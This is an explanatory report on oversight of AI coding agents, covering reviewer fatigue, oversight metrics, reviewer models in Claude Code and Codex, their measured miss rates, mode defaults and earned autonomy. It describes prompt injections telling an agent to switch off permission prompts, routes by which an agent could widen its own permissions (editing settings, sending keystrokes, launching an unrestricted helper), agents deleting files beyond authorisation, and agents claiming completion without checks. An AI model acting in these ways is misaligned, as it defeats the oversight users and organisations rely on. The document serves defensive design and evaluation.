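The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for a lasting loss of skill. Skill does matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, while beginners fixed 17%. But people with more experience of agents did no better or worse than others, which gives no sign of the decline that Mitchell and colleagues expect. A study of 36 people at one point in time couldn't rule out a slow decline, though. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as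 essay writing, or from people's own accounts.

Their remedies are for both the companies that develop agents and the employers that use them. Developers can have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask them at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on. They can also group related changes into one review and let software check anything that doesn't require judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They should also avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approval. If the online shop paid its senior developers a bonus for each change released, for example, they would have a reason not to look hard for faults.

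People could click through extra questions without thinking too, so the shop should save them for consequential decisions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. The rise from 28% to 51% in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can improve when they learn what they missed, but ordinary approval prompts rarely provide that feedback.

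Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary but doubt that they will solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read them. The results from Hossain and colleagues fit this view. Better prompts cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Measures a product team can track

IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly. It suggests monitoring how often people reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean people approve without thinking, and a short response time may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

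These figures are easy to collect but can't show whether a decision was right. To find that out, a team needs to plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and see whether reviewers catch them.

| Measure | Calculation | Warning sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Requests refused or changed ÷ all requests | It falls over time | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
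| Response time | Median time to answer, for each action class | Complex requests take no longer than simple ones | The prompts have become clearer |
| Catch rate | Planted errors caught ÷ planted errors shown | It falls over time | The newer test cases are harder |
| Catch rate by session length | The same calculation for early and late prompts | It is lower late in a session | Different people work the longest sessions |
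| Wrongful refusals | Harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests | They rise along with the catch rate | The team has tightened its rules |

Response times are particularly easy to misread as a measure of how carefully people review. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the summary decided faster than those who saw the log, and they approved fewer unsafe requests. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but part of the difference is probably the time they needed to fix it. Keystrokes would be a worse measure, because monitoring software could record careful reading as idleness. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't.

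Anthropic's experiment suggests that a team can safely plant a dangerous command by changing only the text the reviewer sees and never running the command. If the team plants a defect in finished code, the software must remove it before release, whatever the reviewer decides. Planted errors should appear at random times, so that a comparison of early and late prompts doesn't depend on who works longest. Reviewers should see the result soon afterwards, since feedback may help them improve.

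A small number of test cases gives only a rough estimate. If the shop's reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. At one planted error per working day, the shop would need four weeks to reach 20 cases and 40 weeks to reach 200. It should therefore combine its two reviewers' results at first instead of ranking them against each other.

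Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that measures lose their value once people have a reason to game them. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the override rate can refuse harmless requests to raise it, and one whose bonus depends on response time can leave the prompt open without reviewing it.

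## Letting a second model review routine actions

A designer can have a reviewer model answer the agent's requests, as a middle option between asking a person about every action and asking nobody. For many users the realistic alternative is no review at all, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with almost every prompt switched off. Mistakes in such sessions can do serious damage. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often when users ran Codex with full access, without the sandbox or a reviewer model, and the agent deleted their home folder by mistake.

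### One command in Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code runs each tool call through a series of checks in a fixed order, and the first check that applies usually determines the outcome. Suppose the developer runs the shipping repair in this mode.

Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. A deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for the test command, lets the call run. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules while auto mode is on, because a rule that permits every Python command would let most dangerous actions run without review.

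If no rule matches, Claude Code automatically approves reading and most file edits inside the working folder, so the agent can find the fault and change the shipping function without review. Anthropic accepts this because the user can inspect such edits later through version control.

Nearly everything else, including the command to delete the test database, goes to the reviewer model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic, the reviewer by default blocks the agent from deleting anything that holds data if the agent didn't create it during the session and the user didn't name it. The developer asked the agent to fix shipping charges and never mentioned a database, so the reviewer should block the command.

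The reviewing model decides in up to two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

After a block, the agent receives the reason, usually just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. It could create a second database under a new name and run the tests there. The new command goes through the same checks. If the reviewer allows it, the old records survive and the developer doesn't have to answer a prompt.

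She can still permit the deletion by approving it in Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions or by telling the agent in the conversation. An approval has to name the specific target as well as the action, so a general remark that the agent may delete databases wouldn't be enough.

### What the reviewer model sees

Claude Code gives the reviewer the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It withholds the results of those calls because a file or web page may contain a prompt injection, and the reviewer can't follow instructions it never sees. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, because the agent could assert that the user had already approved a deletion, and the reviewer might accept that claim.

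In Anthropic's tests, also showing the reviewer the explanations and results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user authorised. The reviewer had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool results from the reviewer removes evidence it could use to judge an action. The agent may have looked inside the test database and found only made-up orders, but the reviewer can't see that. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it. Claude Code gives the reviewer a few facts from a more reliable source. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks the project's state directly and passes the result to the reviewer. A separate scan looks for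 prompt injections in tool results and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic describes this withholding for review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many current sessions, Anthropic's servers run the review instead, so customers who depend on the withholding should ask whether it also applies there.

### Codex reviews only at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the equivalent feature in Codex "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox and approval policy stay the same, and the reviewer model answers approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. It does not review actions that the sandbox already allows.

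In the shipping repair, the reviewer therefore does not review Codex's access to the test database if the database is a file in the project folder. If the database runs on a server that the sandbox blocks, Codex has to request access, and the reviewer decides whether to grant it.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, so it could look up what the database contains. The disadvantage is that it also receives text an outsider may have planted.

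Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 to run without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

OpenAI says the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. The proportions also don't measure accuracy, because any harmful actions among the 713 would still count as approvals. The sandbox did more than the reviewer to keep prompts down, so OpenAI advises teams with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox boundary, for example by adding one scratch folder, before making the reviewer more lenient.

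### Error rates and their test sets

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its wrongful-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Most published figures come from the two suppliers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's reviewer in a pilot with Anthropic. In the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits.

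| Reviewer | Test set | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements | Anthropic, on Apollo Research's tests |
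| Claude Code | Actions in 128 vague tasks | 81% missed | Ji and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% caught, so 9.7% missed | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% caught, so 0.7% missed | Trębacz and colleagues |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the 52 actions behind it came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. But 52 is a small sample, and if the reviewer missed nine of those actions, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%.

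The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic could have reported a much lower miss rate by using only the first stage, but the wrongful blocks would have made the product much more annoying to use.

According to Anthropic, Apollo Research tested the reviewer, shared some of its successful attacks, and tested it again after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the shared examples. The overall fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% may slightly overstate the improvement, though, because it includes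 the shared attacks.

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the reviewers because miss rates vary with the test. Claude Code's alone range from 5.7% to 81%. An attempt to send a password to an unknown website is easier to recognise than the deletion of a colleague's files during a clean-up the user requested. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

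The tests also cover different parts of each product. In the study by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer because they were file edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the miss rate was 70.3% and the wrongful-block rate was 31.9%. OpenAI's 90.3% covers only actions that its reviewer judged, so it doesn't measure the harm an agent might do inside the sandbox. The versions also differ, because Anthropic has replaced the model behind its reviewer since publishing the 17% figure.

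Even a test of both products on the same attacks can mislead readers about the reviewers, because the agents' own models differ in how well they resist attacks. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Without any reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the newest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Most of the gap between the products therefore comes from the models, and Claude Code's reviewer had almost no successful attacks left to stop.

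### Limits that the user never stated

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

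Sometimes the information needed to judge an action isn't available. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 tasks that Ji and colleagues used. One task was to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

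The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and piece of software the agent could touch. They had each product's reviewer judge the harmless and overreaching actions recorded from that product's agent again, under each version of the request.

 The results below cover all 143 overreaching actions: 24 from Claude Code, 84 from Codex and 35 from Qwen Code.

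| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter reviewer alone wouldn't achieve. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't consistently help. The agents also behaved better, and none of them proposed an action outside the limits when they repeated all the tasks with those limits stated.

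These rows don't rank the products either, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. Results also vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they covered every limit, but real users will forget some. Even with every limit stated, some errors remained. Codex's reviewer sometimes correctly judged that an action was unauthorised but approved it because the likely damage seemed small.

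The easiest improvement for the shop is to write limits into the agent's standing instructions, such as "delete only databases that you created in this session". The wording of the reviewer's rules also matters. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) added examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules and tested 23 models on synthetic tool calls. All of them detected more hazards with the expanded rules. Jev 1.14's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the number of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 77 to 12 out of 252. Beno's company is developing a product based on such rules.

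Clear limits don't help if the reviewer can't tell from a command what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, a common command for removing temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox, shows the reviewer what changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer blocks the command.

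On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. But it can't recall a message or a payment, so it has to keep the sandbox off the network while it tries the command.

### Harm in flagged real sessions

Test sets can't show whether people who use auto mode suffer less harm in practice, so Anthropic looked for evidence in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm at that level or above occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and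 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so differences in flagging could produce the gap even if the two modes were equally harmful. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions set off more false alarms, the rate is 2.4%.

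Users also chose their own mode, which could have biased the comparison. Developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there are serious, which would put more of the severe cases in the manual group. Giving auto mode the longest and riskiest jobs could have had the opposite effect. The comparison is consistent with the claim that auto mode reduces harm, but a convincing test would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions.

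### When the reviewer keeps blocking

Repeated blocks mean either that the agent keeps trying actions it shouldn't take or that the reviewer is misjudging ordinary work. In either case, Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either limit.

At Anthropic's wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless calls to produce 20 mistaken blocks, so few sessions should reach the total that way. Three mistaken blocks in a row are more likely than they would be if the mistakes were independent, because one gap in the reviewer's knowledge can cause several. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. An administrator can supply that information by listing trusted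 code repositories and services.

OpenAI sets similar limits in Codex, which stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again.

Returning to human approval doesn't work if nobody is there to approve. When Anthropic described auto mode in March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. Current versions refuse the action and let the agent keep working. An overnight job can then finish whatever doesn't depend on the refused action, but the result may look complete to the developer in the morning when it isn't. The shop should have the software list every refused action at the top of the job's report.

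Claude Code also refuses an action if the reviewer returns no decision, for example because a server failed. Auto mode used to leave deletions of critical folders to the reviewer model. Now, by default, the terminal asks the user about these deletions and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

### Whether model review counts as human oversight

Trębacz and colleagues titled their report *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, meaning that no person decides at the moment of action. Whether people still oversee the agent in some other sense is disputed.

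Supporters can point out that people write the rules, receive the cases the agent can't resolve and can stop the work. According to Anthropic, an organisation can also set deny rules that block an action before the reviewer model considers it, and no user can override them. Human approval may provide little oversight, since testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Someone making three decisions instead of 720 has time to think about each, although neither company has shown that people do so.

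The main objection is that users can't judge actions they haven't seen. If the reviewer model wrongly allows an email, the user finds out only after it has been sent. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user moves from approver towards observer for each action the model approves. The agent and its reviewer may also miss the same problems. In the version of Qwen Code that Yang and colleagues tested, one model served as both agent and reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless.

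The suppliers also do not claim that their reviewer models are as good as an attentive person. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and says auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

Models also do not yet review finished code reliably. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each judged 2,180 pieces of code, half of which were wrong. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones, and the strict models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. A team that lets a model approve the agent's commands therefore has more reason to have a person do the final review.

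Much of the disagreement disappears when people consider each class of action separately. If a person can inspect and undo an action later, as with an edit to the shipping function, checking it afterward is real oversight. Only a decision made beforehand can prevent harm from an action that nobody can undo, and the records shouldn't show a model's approval of such an action as a person's.

By that standard, the shop's hands-off mode has human oversight of code changes, because a developer must approve each one before release. It has no human oversight of page fetches. The reviewer model approves those, and a fetch could leak code that nobody can get back. The shop may decide that limiting fetches to five listed sites and using a reviewer model is enough protection, but it should note in its assessment record that no person checks those requests.

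## Setting the starting mode and controlling changes of mode

A user who never opens the mode menu works in whatever mode the product starts in. In the shipping repair, if the developer hasn't picked a mode, the designer's choice of starting mode determines whether she sees the delete command before it runs.

### Claude Code's move to auto mode

Until 14 August 2026, Claude Code started in Manual mode unless someone had set another one. Anthropic then changed the default in three steps.

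| Date in 2026 | Sessions that now start in auto mode |
|---|---|
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 25 September | Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider |
| Late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Anthropic announced the first step a week ahead, and *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported it on the day it took effect. The company left Enterprise customers, customers who pay for direct access to its models, and those who reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft out of this step to give administrators time to review the change. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) says the second step came with version 2.1.283, and a Taiwanese tutorial, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), gives the date. Anthropic says it will email Enterprise customers' administrators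 before the October step reaches them.

Some Claude Code sessions still start in Manual. According to Anthropic, these include sessions in organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and unattended runs for which nobody has set a mode. Sessions that would default to auto mode also start in Manual if an administrator has turned auto mode off or the model doesn't support it. Users who saved their own default keep it, although Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch.

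That last exception limits the new default's effect, because a new default mainly affects people who never chose a mode. Someone who saved `bypassPermissions` stays in that mode unless they accept the offer to switch, and a launch command that turns it on still takes precedence.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more proposed code changes. Those customers chose to adopt the mode, so the figure is weak evidence about people who get it by default.

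In OpenAI's Codex, the starting mode depends instead on the folder, according to the company's documentation from May. Codex checks at launch whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. If it is, Codex recommends a preset called Auto, in which the agent edits files and runs commands inside the folder but asks before acting outside it. In other folders, Codex recommends read-only access. Codex may also start in read-only mode and stay there until the user marks the folder as trusted.

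This approach bases the agent's freedom on how easily someone could undo its mistakes, which is a better basis than the customer's payment plan. The check is crude, though, because version control can restore only the files saved in it, and programmers often leave databases out. Codex could therefore recommend Auto for the shop's code folder even though nothing could restore the old test database.

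### Who may change the mode

Claude Code starts a terminal session in the mode set by the launch command. If the command doesn't set one, Claude Code uses the mode in a settings file, or the built-in default if no settings file sets one.

| Party | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| User | Set a personal default, or switch during a session with a keyboard shortcut | `bypassPermissions` is available only if the user enabled it at launch |
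| Administrator | Set the default for everyone, and remove auto mode or `bypassPermissions` | Setting a default doesn't stop people from switching |
| Project file | Start terminal sessions in Manual, `acceptEdits`, `plan` or `dontAsk` | It can't select `auto` or `bypassPermissions` |
| Agent | Nothing by request in the conversation | It may still try to edit a settings file |

The user has the easiest controls. A permission prompt for a shell command can include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. This is convenient, but the user may be thinking only about that command, and her answer also decides who reviews all the later ones. Moving to `bypassPermissions` is harder because the user has to enable it at launch and accept a warning the first time.

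An administrator who wants to prevent auto mode has to remove it, because users can still switch to it when Manual is only the default. The removal also has to apply to sessions that are already running. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.251 fixed a fault that let sessions already in auto mode stay in it until they ended, even after an administrator removed the mode. Before the fix, banning auto mode during an incident would not have stopped agents already running in it.

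A project file deserves less trust than either, because it comes with the code. If a downloaded project could start sessions in `bypassPermissions`, its author could turn off permission prompts on other people's computers. Claude Code therefore ignores that value in a project file and starts the session in Manual mode.

If a project file sets the starting mode to `auto`, Anthropic says that Claude Code ignores the setting and uses the built-in default instead of the user's saved choice. This was cautious when the built-in default was Manual. The built-in default is now auto mode, so the documentation implies that a developer who saved Manual as her own default would start in auto mode in that project. A project file can also loosen her choice directly by selecting `acceptEdits`, because project settings override personal ones. A simpler rule would let a project file make the starting mode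 stricter but never looser.

### Why an agent must not widen its own permissions

A limit doesn't constrain an agent that can lift it. For example, an attacker could hide text in a web page instructing the agent to switch to `bypassPermissions`. If the agent could make that switch, the attacker would need to fool it only once, because almost none of its later actions would need approval. The agent could also switch modes without an attacker's involvement, because an agent that can't finish a repair may treat a blocked command as another fault to fix.

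In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include least privilege among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. An agent that can grant itself more permissions effectively has all the permissions it can grant itself.

In its September documentation, Anthropic told users that asking Claude in chat to change the mode doesn't work. The control is outside the conversation, so persuading the model isn't enough to change the mode. But an agent with a command line could get around the control by editing a settings file, sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, or starting a second agent with the safeguards turned off.

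In auto mode, the reviewer model blocks the keystrokes and the unsafe second agent by default, and it decides whether the agent may change protected settings files. These safeguards depend on the model detecting the attempt. The stricter `--restricted` option prevents the reviewer from approving any change to a protected file. In `bypassPermissions`, the agent can edit those files freely, so it could loosen the rules for later sessions as well as its own. The settings are therefore safest in a location that the agent's account can't write to.

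### Four failures in practice

**A display shows the wrong mode.** A developer can use her phone to follow a Claude Code session running on her computer. Before version 2.1.202, those sessions didn't report their mode, so the phone could show the wrong one. According to Anthropic, only the label was wrong, since the software still based its prompts on the real mode and sent them to the phone.

A wrong label can still do harm. Someone who sees "Manual" and receives no prompts for an hour will assume that the agent has changed nothing. The September documentation still described one such mismatch. The only mode the phone can't show is `bypassPermissions`, which has the fewest safeguards. A session never reports it to the phone, so if somebody switches to it at the computer, the phone keeps showing the previous mode. A display should show "unknown" when it can't confirm the mode.

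If the developer tells the agent not to push (upload) its changes, that limit lasts in auto mode until she lifts it. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met.

The "don't push" limit can still be lost when Claude Code shortens the conversation, because the reviewer model finds it by rereading the conversation at each check. If her message is gone by the afternoon, the reviewer applies its usual rules, which allow pushes to the project's own repository. Anthropic recommends using a deny rule instead, but that rule matches commands as written and can miss a push written differently, so the shop should also restrict who can push on the server that holds the code. A product could help by offering to save "don't push" as a rule as soon as the user types it.

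**A helper agent can run under looser rules than its parent.** Coding agents can start helper agents to handle parts of a job, and the file that defines a helper can set that helper's mode. Without a rule to prevent it, an agent that needs permission to delete files could pass the deletion to a helper that doesn't.

In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the mode set in the helper's file. The reviewer model checks the task before the helper starts, applies the parent's rules to each of the helper's actions, and examines the helper's work and report at the end. If the final check finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a warning at the top. By then the helper has finished, so the warning can stop the parent from relying on bad work but can't undo that work.

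Sessions can also send messages to one another. By default, a session in `bypassPermissions` holds a message from another of the user's sessions until the user approves it, unless the sender reports that it is also bypassing prompts. This makes it harder for a restricted agent to use an unrestricted agent's permissions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a security specialist's guide to granting AI agents authority, states the general principle that an agent allowed to draft messages but not send them gains no right to send by handing its draft to an agent that can. Giving each agent its own account doesn't enforce this, because the second agent would be using its own valid permission. The software has to check who requested the action as well as who carries it out.

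Since version 2.1.302, unattended Claude Code runs start in Manual mode unless someone sets another mode. In Manual, they refuse any call that needs approval unless a rule or program has allowed it in advance. Codex also refuses an action if its reviewer model's review fails or times out.

Refusing an action is safe, but the script that started the job may still record a success. According to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), a version released on 4 December ends an unattended run with an error code if auto mode couldn't check an action. The shop's overnight script could use that code to alert a developer, but the job's report still needs its list of refused actions.

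It is dangerous for an agent to treat silence as agreement. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a version released on 1 July in which the agent carried on if nobody answered its question within about 60 seconds. The answer to a question about the work can matter as much as the answer to a permission prompt. If the agent asks whether anyone needs the old test records while the developer is away from her desk, it cannot infer from her silence whether they are needed.

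### Autonomy that an agent earns and can lose

Some designers want an agent's record to determine how much autonomy it has. In *Soei*, Intel engineers Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents. An agent would have to produce more evidence to reach each higher level and would qualify separately for each kind of task.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
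|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of how often work ends unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval at each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a clear flag where there is none; no leaked passwords |
| L3 | Run several sessions and helpers that build on each other's work | Exact file versions for every hand-off; checks behind at least 95% of completion claims |
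| L4 | Merge and release code within a set policy | Signed records of where each piece of work came from, tests with known answers, and a log that others can replay |

An agent would automatically drop one autonomy level if a measure crossed its threshold in testing or live use. This could happen if, for example, a new model finished more of its work without checking it.

Khan and Kumar K S used 45 real sessions to measure how far one coding agent was from these standards. They estimate that 23.4% of the agent's code-editing episodes ended with no check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing, but only 136 (42.2%) had a check between the edit and being marked complete. Meeting the L3 target would have required checks on 306.

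The sessions came from one developer using one product, so other teams' figures will differ. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent could run the shop's tests, see two fail and still get credit for checking. The automatic demotion is only a design so far, since the prototype observes agents but cannot restrict them.

Zeltser's matrix relies on named people and dates. Each row covers one workflow and sets a separate level for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. At his L2, a person approves every action. At L3 the agent acts alone within set limits, and at L4 it acts alone and somebody audits its actions later. Only the person accountable for the workflow may raise a level.

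In an invented example, an agent cleans up a company's firewall rules every month. It may turn off rules that nobody has used for 90 days (L3), but an engineer must approve each permanent deletion (L2). The first outage caused by a cleanup would justify requiring approval to turn off rules too (L2). Two quarters without problems would justify letting the agent delete rules within limits. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser gives a similar trigger: an agent that removes phishing emails could lose autonomy after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter.

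Every row also expires, after six months in the firewall example. Anything above L2 then drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. Unlike a trigger such as an outage, expiry doesn't depend on somebody noticing it. Zeltser intends the extra approvals to be a nuisance, so that people renew the row, revise it or retire the agent.

This fallback is weak because it relies on human approval being the stronger safeguard. If the shop's hands-off mode expired, developers would have to approve up to 180 commands a day and every file the agent read, and few people stay careful through that many prompts. For such work, an expired grant should fall back to read-only access.

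### What a clean record can show

The main objection to earned autonomy is that a good record under easy conditions is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose the shop's agent completes 12 tasks a day for 65 working days without an incident. If no harm occurs in *n* similar tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. For 780 tasks, that is about one harmful task in 260, so at the same pace the shop could still have about 12 incidents a year.

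Even that limit holds only if future tasks resemble past ones. The agent would delete the test database only if it found the database out of date, which may have happened in eight of the 780 tasks. The other 772 give the shop almost no evidence about this mistake, and for eight tasks without a deletion, the exact upper limit is 31%.

The firewall example has the same difficulty. A rule that the company needs only for its annual accounts could look unused for 90 days, and two clean quarters might not include the week when someone needs it. The record also comes from a period when an engineer had to approve every deletion. If the engineer refused three bad proposals, no outage followed, and the agent's record looks clean because of a safeguard that the promotion would remove. The accountable person should therefore count refused proposals as well as incidents.

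A team can gather better evidence by creating the rare situation on purpose. If the shop gave the agent an out-of-date database in 300 sandboxed trials and it never deleted records that someone needed, the upper limit for that situation would fall to about 1%. Khan and Kumar K S have planned but not yet built a collection of test tasks with hidden answers. Such tests cover only the situations someone thought of, so a promoted agent still needs a limit on how much damage it can do. In another of Zeltser's examples, an agent that disconnects infected computers can earn the right to act alone on up to five workstations per incident.

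## Recognising changes that call for a new risk review

The shop's assessment record describes its coding agent as of 1 December 2026, with one model version, one instruction file, five action classes and two reviewers. Suppose that in January a developer connects the agent to the shop's help desk so it can read customers' complaints about the checkout page. The model and the modes are unchanged, but the record is now out of date because the agent reads text written by outsiders and sees customers' personal data.

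The shop needs a renewed review, which is a new risk assessment, partial or full, prompted by a change in the execution conditions. Not every change requires one. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance what triggers a review and names four kinds of trigger: technical (a model update or a modified tool), environmental (a new business context), performance (unusual behaviour or worse results) and regulatory (new compliance requirements). Performance triggers are easy to miss because an agent's results can get worse even when nobody has changed the agent.

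### Comparing a change with the record

No single source sets out a complete method for judging a change. The four questions below combine IMDA's advice, a proposal for banks, and lessons from incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Whoever wants the change first writes it as an edit to the assessment record, with the old and new entries side by side, and then asks:

- Does it add an action, or another system that the agent can reach?
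- Does it raise the worst plausible loss, or make harm harder to undo?
- Does it weaken an intervention point, for example by giving reviewers less time?
- Does it invalidate earlier tests, because the agent may now behave differently in the same situation?

| Answers | Response | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| No to all four | Log it | Records the old and new entries, the date and who answered the questions |
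| At least one yes, but no new action class, no greater loss and no intervention point removed | Retest the affected part | Repeats the tests of the action classes and intervention points involved |
| A new action class, a greater or less reversible loss, an intervention point removed, or a failed retest | Review in full | Writes a new record and reconsiders the modes and intervention points |

If nobody can answer a question, the team should treat the answer as yes. Regulators' definitions of a significant change may require a review even when the answers to these questions don't.

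Adding a sixth documentation site to the shop's list of five lets the agent reach another system, but this change needs only a retest because fetching documentation is already an action class with its own limits. The help-desk connection needs a full review because it adds an action class and exposes personal data.

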